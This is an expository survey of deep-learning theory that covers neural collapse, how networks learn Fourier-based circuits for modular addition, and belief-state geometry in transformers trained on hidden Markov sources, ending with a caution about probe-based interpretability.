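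The last hidden layer has one neuron for each pair of letters. The AB neuron has a weight of −1 on A and B and +1 on the other three letters. Up to a common scale, its input is −2 for class AB, 0 for a class that shares one letter with AB, such as AC, and +2 for a class that shares none, such as CD. These inputs still have rank 5. ReLU replaces the −2 with zero, and the resulting 10-by-10 table of neurons and classes has rank 10, so the final weight matrix can produce a separate output for each class. The construction is based on the triangular graph, which connects pairs that share a letter.

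Súkeník and colleagues proved that this arrangement has a lower loss than the collapsed one if the model has three weight layers and at least ten classes, or four or more weight layers and at least six classes. The proof also requires every layer to be at least as wide as the number of classes. The theorem shows that collapse to orthogonal means is not optimal, but it does not identify the best arrangement. At any optimum, all the training images of a class still share a single point in the last hidden layer, which is one part of neural collapse.

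They then trained the model itself with four layers and ten classes. Its middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8, and a few runs produced exactly the triangular pattern. They also attached small fully connected networks to ResNet20, an ordinary image network, and trained the combined network with the standard form of weight decay. The third added layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it had rank 5 to 7, and they again found the triangular pattern. These results required unusually strong weight decay. The CIFAR-10 setting was 0.08, 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used.

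### Why training often still finds the collapsed solution

Súkeník and colleagues found that networks often reached the collapsed arrangement, despite its higher loss, when weight decay was weak or layers were wide. Wider networks were more likely to end at this worse solution in these experiments, even though they can represent everything that narrower ones can.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, offered a partial explanation. They studied a version with linear layers and cross-entropy loss, and proved that collapse is not optimal there either. Their proof constructs a better solution from a structure they had already seen in experiments, so they did not predict that structure in advance. They also proved that when weight decay is weak, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction from the collapsed solution, so gradient descent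 can settle there. As the layers get wider, the set of collapsed solutions gains dimensions faster than the sets of lower-rank solutions, which may make collapse easier to reach.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) returns to the path of training, without weight decay, and shows that depth alone is enough to favour low rank. In its linear model, each mode of the output starts with a small strength a. With one weight layer after the free activations, all modes initially grow at about the same percentage rate, and differences between them even out. With three layers, the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to √a, so a mode four times as strong grows at twice the percentage rate. Small initial differences therefore widen, and some modes hardly develop.

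Widening the network counteracts this. Garrod and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with small random weights, the outputs first move towards the simplex frame. The modes start out nearly equal, so depth has little difference to amplify. By the time the outputs are large, the collapsed arrangement has become stable. Their analysis of the growing modes assumes specially structured starting weights, but networks with small random weights behaved similarly in experiments. In ResNet20 with extra layers, the effective rank fell as they added more of these layers and generally rose as they made them wider.

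The global minimum is therefore an unreliable guide to what training produces. The single-layer model describes many ordinary classifiers better than the deeper model's optimum does, even though the deeper model includes more of the network. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, may be part of the reason. Most of the networks in the original experiments had them, and Garrod and colleagues note that VGG, which lacks them, showed the weakest convergence to collapse. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reports that collapse is again the optimum in both types of network when they are deep.

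### When the classes are tokens

A language model is also a classifier, with the next token as the class, but it violates nearly every condition for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. A simplex frame of that many vectors needs at least 29,232 dimensions, but their widest model had 1,024. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and the context often doesn't determine the next token. For example, more than half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those.

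Some of the properties nevertheless strengthened in larger and longer-trained models. Activations for the same next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between token means, and the means spread more evenly in all directions. The model's predicted token also matched the token with the nearest mean more often. But the means did not form a simplex frame, and the classifier vectors did not consistently align better with the token means as scale increased.

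Abrahao measured 14 pretrained language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion weights. In 13 of them, 79 to 91% of the variance in a layer near the output was among contexts with the same next token. Under full collapse, this share would be zero. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 69%, whose activations had an unusual geometry. The share showed no consistent trend with model size.

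More training would not remove this variation, because the model needs it. "She" may be almost certain after one context and merely possible after another. The model has to output different probabilities in the two cases, so it needs different activations, even if the next token turns out to be "she" both times. Abrahao proved a related lower bound for a category of two tokens. If the context carries information I about which of them comes next, the average squared distance D of the activations from their mean satisfies

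D ≥ 16 q(1−q) I / B²

where q is the average probability of the first token and B is the maximum length of the difference between the two classifier vectors. The bound covers the total spread within the category, so it does not determine how much of the spread lies within a single token.

The same work derives a prediction from weight decay. For a category of n tokens, the squared lengths of the classifier vectors add up to n times the squared length of their average, plus a term for their spread around it. Weight decay therefore penalizes the average vector more in a category with many distinct tokens, so that vector should be shorter. Abrahao found this ordering in all 24 combinations of model, data and categories tested. An earlier draft had conjectured that the ordering would depend on how often the tokens occur. Because the theory changed after that draft, the agreement is hard to count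 as an advance prediction.

The collapse models also leave out the order of events during training and the similarities between inputs. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on toy languages in which related inputs had unrelated labels. One language had a separate label for each combination of two colours and four shapes, such as red circle. The unconstrained features model treats these eight labels as equally different. But early in training, the networks placed inputs with a shared colour or shape close together. This grouping faded later, and the largest networks moved towards the symmetric frame.

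Pretrained language models behave differently. In saved checkpoints of Pythia, Abrahao found that the share of variance lying between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5 to 7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

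## Can theory tell which method a network will learn for arithmetic?

Theory can partly tell which method a network will learn. For small networks that add numbers modulo a prime, theorists have derived that the weights should form sine and cosine waves. They have also derived which frequencies a network should use and, in one setting, the order in which it should learn them. Experimenters had already found the waves, so only the frequencies and the order can count as advance predictions. The derivations do not show how a transformer combines the waves, and researchers still disagree about that.

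### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, on which the count returns to 0 after p − 1. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs one of p possible answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 and worked out from its weights how it computes the answer.

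Their network turns each number into an angle. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. It then combines the two points using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct.

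Suppose p = 7 and k = 1, so that each step around the circle is about 51.4°. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the position of 1. This is correct, since 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because a turn of 411° ends in the same place as a turn of 51°.

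The correct answer scores 1 here, and the best wrong answers score 0.62. With p = 113 the best wrong answers would score 0.998, so one frequency would leave the correct answer barely ahead. Adding the scores for several frequencies separates the answers better. In the small example, frequencies 1, 2 and 3 give a total of 3 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

The transformer relied on five of the 56 available frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those five explained 95% of the variance in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed the others, it did slightly better. The network therefore uses the five frequencies, which a probe alone could not have shown.

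### The long delay

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only its five key frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily, starting well before accuracy on new pairs improved. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped last, while weight decay was removing those answers. However, the researchers could define these measures only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network.

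One theory of the delay made predictions in advance. As Barez and colleagues recount, Varma and colleagues (2023) described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use their weights. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, so memorising should be the more efficient method when there are few enough examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalised would return to memorising if training continued on a much smaller dataset ("ungrokking"), and that a network trained on a dataset of intermediate size could reach only partial accuracy on new pairs ("semi-grokking"). Their experiments showed both effects. However, these predictions concern accuracy and do not specify the structure of either circuit.

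### Deriving the waves from the margin

A network can do the task without waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe one that stores each of the p² sums in its own pair of neurons, and in which no frequency dominates. They attribute the waves to the larger margin that a wave-based network achieves with weights of the same size. The margin for a pair (a, b) is the score of the correct answer minus the highest wrong score, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs. An earlier theorem shows that as weight decay shrinks towards zero, the margin at the global minimum of the loss approaches the largest possible value. The analysis therefore describes the global minimum but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

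Their network has one hidden layer and squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU:

f(a, b) = Σ (u_a + v_b)² w, summed over the neurons

Each neuron has a list u with one weight for every possible first number, a list v for the second number, and a list w for the answers. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so Morwani and colleagues measure the network's size by the L2,3 norm, (Σ ℓᵢ³)^(1/3), where ℓᵢ is the ordinary length of all of neuron i's weights taken together. If the network's size is held fixed under this norm, shifting weight between equally good neurons doesn't change the average margin. Under the ordinary norm, the average margin would be largest when one neuron had all the weight, and one neuron cannot solve the task.

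The proof first replaces the margin with a quantity that is easier to maximise, the correct score minus the mean wrong score, averaged over all p² pairs. This average is never smaller than the margin. So if a network maximises the average, has the same margin on every pair and gives all wrong answers equal scores, it also has the largest possible margin.

A single neuron contributes to the average

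2/((p−1)p²) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over j ≠ 0

where û(j) records the strength and phase of frequency j in the list u. A frequency counts only if it appears in all three lists, and it counts as a product of three strengths. The limit on the neuron's size, however, applies to the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of 1.41 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products together are then only 71% of what a single frequency would give. The best neuron therefore has one frequency, with a cosine wave in each list, and its phases satisfy θu + θv = θw.

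The last step combines 4(p−1) of these neurons into a network that gives all wrong answers the same score. This requires every frequency, just as the example with p = 7 needed all three to bring every wrong answer to −0.5. Morwani and colleagues conclude that in any network at least this wide, every maximum-margin solution has one frequency per neuron and uses all (p−1)/2 frequencies. Its margin is exactly

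√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

They trained a 500-neuron network of this type with p = 71 and a small penalty on the L2,3 norm. Its margin approached the calculated value, almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared in the network.

Much of this accounts for earlier findings. Morwani and colleagues wanted to explain the waves that Nanda and colleagues had found, and Andrey Gromov had already constructed a similar wave-based network by hand. The new claims were that each neuron uses exactly one frequency, that the network as a whole uses every frequency, and that the margin has a particular value. These claims are specific enough that an experiment could show they are wrong, but the main test was on the toy network that the theorem describes.

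### More numbers and other groups

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to sums of k numbers modulo p, using neurons that raise their input to the power k. The theorem requires a width of 2^(2k−2) · (p−1), which quadruples with each additional number. When the researchers trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, each neuron again had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 23 frequencies. A one-layer transformer matched the prediction less closely, because each dimension of its attention weights mixed two waves of different frequencies.

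Morwani and colleagues also extended the theorem from addition to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be performed one after another, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two operations, the network has to output the single operation that has the same effect as performing both in order. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to performing the operations in turn. Irreducible representations cannot be split into smaller ones. For addition modulo p, the irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency.

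The theorem implies that each neuron's weights should come from one irreducible representation. If the group meets a further condition, the network should also use every irreducible representation except the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to every group element. The groups of reorderings of three, four and five objects meet this condition, and networks trained on them with the L2,3 penalty behaved as predicted. In groups that don't meet it, the largest margin may involve only some of the representations. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had already reported that trained networks use irreducible representations, so this theorem, too, mainly explained something already known.

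### Where ordinary training departs from the theorem

When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights was at its main frequency, instead of the 100% the theorem predicts. The transformer with p = 113 departed much further from the theorem, using five frequencies when the largest margin requires 56. It also violated several of the theorem's assumptions, because it had attention, was trained on under a third of the pairs, and stopped training after a finite time.

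Training time may account for part of the gap. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 for 20,000 passes, continuing long after they had generalised. The number of frequencies the networks used kept rising and approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the networks had generalised, they kept only a few frequencies.

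Schiffman describes this growth as unexpected and explains it afterwards with a short calculation. Suppose frequency k has amplitude α_k, adds α_kψ_k to the margin for some positive number ψ_k, and adds α_k² to the weight decay penalty. The penalty for a given margin is then smallest when each α_k is proportional to ψ_k, which means using every frequency. If ten frequencies are equally useful, using all ten gives a tenth of the penalty of using one for the same margin.

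The same model gives a formula for the time between memorising and generalising:

τ = −Ω log(1 − p_crit/p)

Here Ω is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, and p_crit is the value of p below which the network should never generalise. In Schiffman's experiments, τ varied as weight decay to the power −0.95, close to the predicted −1, although others had already observed this relationship. The dependence on p also matched closely, but only after Schiffman fitted both Ω and p_crit to the data. The fitted p_crit was about 21, and networks with p = 11, 13 and 17 did fail to generalise within 50,000 steps.

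### Which frequency comes first?

The margin analysis describes where training should end but not how it gets there. Kunin and colleagues derived the order in which frequencies appear using alternating gradient flows, their two-phase method for networks with tiny starting weights. They represent the number a by shifting a fixed list x of p values by a places. The usual one-hot code, with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, is a special case.

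For this task, the direction in which a small neuron turns depends on the same product of three strengths as in the margin proof, but with each frequency weighted by the cube of its strength in the input code x. Every small neuron therefore turns towards the strongest frequency in x. Meanwhile, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Once a group of at least six neurons has grown, the network can fit that frequency as well as possible, and the loss drops by |x̂(k)|²/p, where x̂(k) is the strength of frequency k in x. The network is then near a new saddle point, where the next strongest frequency dominates.

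The theory gives a lower bound on the time before the network learns each frequency, proportional to p^(3/2)/|x̂(k)|³. Halving a frequency's strength, |x̂(k)|, therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

To test the predicted order, Kunin and colleagues trained a network of 18 neurons with p = 20 and an input code made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula implies that the loss starts near 6.56 and falls in steps to 1.56, 0.31 and 0. The network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and its training curves closely matched a numerical simulation of the theory from the same starting weights.

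The prediction is precise, and the order was not known before, but the setting is narrow. The experimenters chose the strengths that determine the order. Most experiments use a one-hot code, in which all frequencies are equally strong, so the rule gives no order for them. The derivation also assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, and it applies to two-layer networks trained with squared error.

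He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed the one-hot case with cross-entropy loss. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently of all the others. If α is its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights and D the mismatch between their phases, then approximately

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

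dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

Growth is fastest when the phases match, and it speeds up as the strengths increase, so the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate the neuron. Since the starting weights are random, different neurons settle on different frequencies, and a wide network covers them all. In He and colleagues' experiment with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, all 11 frequencies appeared. A theorist could in principle calculate which frequency a neuron will learn from its starting weights, but there is no general order. They present the equations as an explanation of patterns they had already seen in trained networks. Their proofs about training cover its early part, mainly for squared activations, with an extension to ReLU.

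They also calculated the scores an ideal network of this type would give. On a suitable scale, every answer starts at −1, the correct answer gets an extra p/2, and the answers 2a and 2b each get an extra p/4. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer 1 would score 2.5, the answers 6 and 3 would each score 0.75, and all others would score −1.

These results depend on the network's width. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) answered an open question by proving that a single ReLU neuron need not settle on one frequency. For any prime p of at least 5, random starting weights have a positive probability of leading the neuron either to stop responding altogether or to memorise one entry of the addition table. In Memana's examples, all frequencies end up equally strong. Gradient descent alone therefore does not guarantee single-frequency neurons.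 This is consistent with the margin theorem, which requires at least 4(p−1) neurons.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can contain the same circles and still add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method described above, which they call the clock algorithm. The other had fixed attention, so all it could do before its MLP layer was add the two inputs.

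The fixed-attention network used what they call the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint identifies the sum, so the network has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The clock algorithm needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. Its scores are

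|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but their sum is different, so the midpoint of opposite numbers doesn't determine their sum.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. The correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the fixed-attention network but not in the ordinary transformer. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because the circles fail on different pairs. When they varied attention strength and network width, the algorithm that networks learned switched sharply between the two,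 and some networks used neither.

The margin theorem did not predict this split. It applies to a network without attention, and both algorithms have the waves it specifies in the weights.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. When p = 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it, because its wave repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps. The neuron therefore detects something like a remainder on division by four. Neurons with other frequencies detect other approximate remainders, and together these identify one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders on division by several suitable divisors determine it within a certain range. The pattern appeared in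 both clock and pizza transformers. However, the unified account is a coarser description, and the two networks still differ measurably in how they score opposite pairs.

A similar dispute concerns networks trained on other groups. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such a network multiplies the matrices of a representation and scores each answer by the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries). *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, examined networks trained to combine reorderings of five and six objects, and concluded that they instead sort the reorderings into cosets (equal-sized blocks generated by a smaller group inside the larger one). The margin theorem predicts that the weights will align with irreducible representations, but that alignment is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

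### Numbers in pretrained language models

Language models mostly add ordinary numbers written in base ten, so the theorems do not apply to them directly, but Kunin and colleagues cite two studies that give evidence of similar structure. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) found waves of different frequencies in a language model that they trained further on addition. Slow waves helped estimate the size of the answer, and fast waves helped determine properties such as whether it was odd or even. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate.

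*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Interventions on the activations indicated that the models use this helix to add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the method is a version of the clock algorithm.

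Other studies describe less uniform methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in language models to a sparse set of neurons, each responding to a simple pattern, such as an operand or a result within a certain range. Their combined effect usually favours the correct answer, though no single neuron computes it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another worked like a lookup table for final digits, in which 6 and 9 lead to an answer ending in 5.

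These findings are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 has a period of 10, so one researcher could describe it as part of a wave and another as an entry in a table. The findings differ on whether one general procedure or many narrow rules explain most of the computation.

The theory of small networks did not predict the particular periods found in language models. The margin theorem predicts that a network will use every frequency, whereas language models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which fit the way people write numbers in base ten. The work on small networks gave researchers a reason to look for waves and a method for finding them, but a theory that predicts which waves a language model contains would have to account for the text it learned from.

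## Can a model's internal beliefs be derived from its data source?

Theorists can derive a model's internal beliefs from its data source when the source is artificial and its rules are known. These beliefs are the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the source's hidden states. Several groups have calculated the geometry of these probabilities and then found it in small transformers. The calculation describes the ideal predictor, not how a network is trained. The evidence from pretrained language models is mixed, and very little of it comes from natural text.

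### Hidden states and the belief update

A hidden Markov model is a source that is always in one of several states hidden from an observer. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. For each token x, the entry in row i and column j of a matrix T(x) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j.

An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state η, a row of probabilities with one entry per hidden state. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

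η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new entries add up to one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its states are S0, S1 and SR, named after what each emits next. An observer starts with probability 1/3 on each state and then sees a 1. S0 cannot emit a 1. S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, so the probability of seeing a 1 and ending in SR is 1/3. SR emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, so the probability of seeing a 1 and ending in S0 is 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 on SR and 1/3 on S0. If the next token is also a 1, the source must have been in SR and is now in S0, and the observer knows its state from then on.

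Only seven beliefs are reachable here, and three of them give the next token the same 50% chance of being a 1. They are the starting belief, the belief after "10" (half on S0 and half on S1) and the belief after "01" (certainty of SR). But they give different probabilities for later tokens. After "01", for example, the token after next must be a 0. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information required for the prediction one step later.

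Shai and colleagues therefore conjectured that a trained transformer represents the whole belief. They acknowledge that the argument is less direct for a transformer, which can reread earlier tokens, than for a recurrent network, which has to carry everything forward in one state.

### Why the beliefs can form a fractal

The main test used a source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α, and each of the other two with probability β = (1−α)/2. Any state can produce any token, so an observer never becomes certain of the current state.

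A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each update first accounts for a possible change of state by multiplying the point's distance from the centre by 1−3x. The token then moves the point towards the matching corner. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an A changes the belief from equal thirds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and a B then changes it to about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The same tokens in the opposite order give about (0.51, 0.32, 0.17).

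Each token therefore maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. After one token the belief lies in one of three such triangles, after two tokens in one of nine smaller ones, and so on. In the long run, the set of reachable beliefs consists of three shrunken copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies. If the copies leave gaps between them, the gaps repeat at every scale, and the set is a fractal.

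### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3 tokens. For every possible input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream and calculated the ideal belief. They then fit a linear regression from the activations to the beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, although the training data did not include the hidden states.

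They ran two controls on the regression. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, it placed the other 80% about as accurately. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed the same fractal, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The regression therefore needed matching information in the activations to produce the fractal. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the loss fell.

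Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. Its next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief:

P(A) = β + (α−β)(x + (1−3x)η_A)

and likewise for B and C. Unless α = β or x = 1/3, this can be reversed, so a network that represented only its next-token probabilities could show the same fractal.

The second test avoids this problem. The RRXOR source emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 different beliefs about the source's state, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the projected activations for each pair of beliefs. These distances correlated much more strongly with the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The comparison favours beliefs somewhat, because the projection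 was fitted to them. But the fit could not have separated beliefs with the same next-token prediction if the activations had encoded only that prediction.

Shai and colleagues found the RRXOR geometry only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one long list; no single layer contained it. The theory allows this, since layers before the last can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, but it doesn't predict which layers will hold the belief or require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

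Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield had studied Mess3 in 2017, but nobody had reported its belief geometry inside a neural network. The prediction was also unusually specific, since it gave a position for every input. The test's main limitations are that it used toy networks and that the same group made and tested the prediction. Keenan Pepper later found the same geometries in recurrent networks.

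### A second fractal that the theory missed

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. The final activations matched the belief fractal, but the activations between the attention step and the MLP formed a different fractal, which the original theory had not predicted.

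They traced the difference to a limit of attention. The exact update is recursive, so the effect of each token depends on the belief before it. An attention head can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The best it can do is to calculate how each token on its own would change the starting belief π, and add the changes:

r = π + Σ [P(current state | token s) − π], summed over the tokens s so far

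In Mess3, the contribution of a token n steps back is multiplied by (1−3x)ⁿ. The sum of these contributions is close to the exact belief for short inputs but overcounts repeated evidence. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a long run of A tokens brings the exact belief in the matching state to 0.82, whereas the sum gives 0.93.

The formula also implies that attention weights should be multiplied by 1−3x with each step back, whatever the tokens are. The vectors that attention adds for the three tokens should point towards the corners of a triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns. When x is above 1/3, 1−3x is negative, so the contributions should alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Single-head networks performed worse on such sources. Networks with two heads learned the predicted solution, with one head supplying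 the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

Piotrowski and colleagues explained the intermediate fractal after the fact, but the formula implies that a second head is needed, and that could have turned out false. They also displayed the geometry with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using belief labels, so a fitted map cannot have created the resemblance. The match was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and weakened outside that range. They did not derive how the MLP turns one fractal into the other, or why gradient descent finds this solution.

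### Sources with several parts

Five independent three-state sources have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a general belief about all of them varies in 242 dimensions. If the observer's beliefs about the sources remain independent after every token, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information in only 10 dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) predicted that transformers would use the 10-dimensional form and represent each source in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

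To test this, they ran three Mess3 sources and two of another type in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marked the five parts. Capturing 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The five subspaces were nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal, since their dimensions added up to 14 and together they spanned 12. Larger networks gave similar results, even though they had ample room for the joint form.

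The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the ideal beliefs about different parts depend on one another. The compact form then loses information, but networks still adopted it within a few hundred steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions. The theory describes both forms but doesn't derive the networks' preference for the compact one from the equations of training. Recurrent networks followed the prediction less closely as they became wider. In all these sources, the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one with a next-output prediction for that part, so the experiments test how the subspaces are arranged, not whether networks keep information beyond what they need to predict the next token.

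In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to two interacting agents, small automata that each take the other's output as input. They proved that an observer who sees every output can still keep a separate belief about each agent, provided the initial beliefs are independent. Linear maps recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer's activations with R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the part of the activations that encoded one agent's belief, the output moved about 98% of the way to the prediction for the new belief. Such edits worked less well for some other sources.

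In a later experiment, several agents formed a ring, and each passed its output to the next. For N agents, the compact form needs up to 8N dimensions and the joint form up to 9ᴺ − 1. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation was within one of the value for the compact form.

Hiding one agent's outputs should make the task more complex, because the observer's beliefs about the two agents then become entangled. In one set of sources, this raised the dimension of the ideal belief from 8 to about 22. The dimension in the trained networks rose from an average of 16 to 27. The theory predicted the direction of the change much better than it predicted the dimensions themselves.

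### Trees and inside-outside computation

Sentences have a nested structure that a short list of hidden states describes poorly. A probabilistic grammar generates a sentence from the top down, by expanding one symbol into two or three others, then expanding each of those, until only tokens remain. The observer sees the tokens but not the tree. The inside-outside algorithm, which computational linguists have used since 1979, calculates the ideal prediction for a missing token in two passes:

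- the inside pass works upwards from short stretches of tokens to long ones, and calculates the probability that each symbol would generate each stretch;
- the outside pass works downwards from the top of the tree, and uses the rest of the sentence to determine which symbols fit each position.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from a random three-level grammar, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau. Let v be the number of symbols at each level and f the fraction of possible combinations that the grammar allows. A network that uses only the preceding two tokens should reach a loss of about

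ln(vf) + (1−f) ln 2

on sentences in which every symbol expands into three. The second term arises because the last three tokens may look like one group of three when the final two really form a pair. It disappears once the network can recognise genuine groups of three. With v = 8 and f = 1/4, the two plateaus are at about 1.21 and 0.69, and lower ones follow as the network uses more levels of the grammar. The measured losses agreed well with these values.

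Particular hidden symbols became readable to linear probes at the plateaus that required them. In 6- and 12-layer networks, the highest symbol in the tree became readable around the middle layer, and later layers refined the token prediction. When every training sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer network instead processed one level of the grammar per layer.

Earlier studies had reported that trained transformers approximate the inside-outside algorithm, so the new results are the calculated plateaus and their links to particular symbols. The theory does not give the timing of each step. Parley relied on probes and did not test whether changing a symbol's representation changes the model's prediction.

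### What a fitted map can hide

Most of this evidence depends on fitting a map to a target that the theory supplies, and this can make a wrong hypothesis look right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and related methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish.

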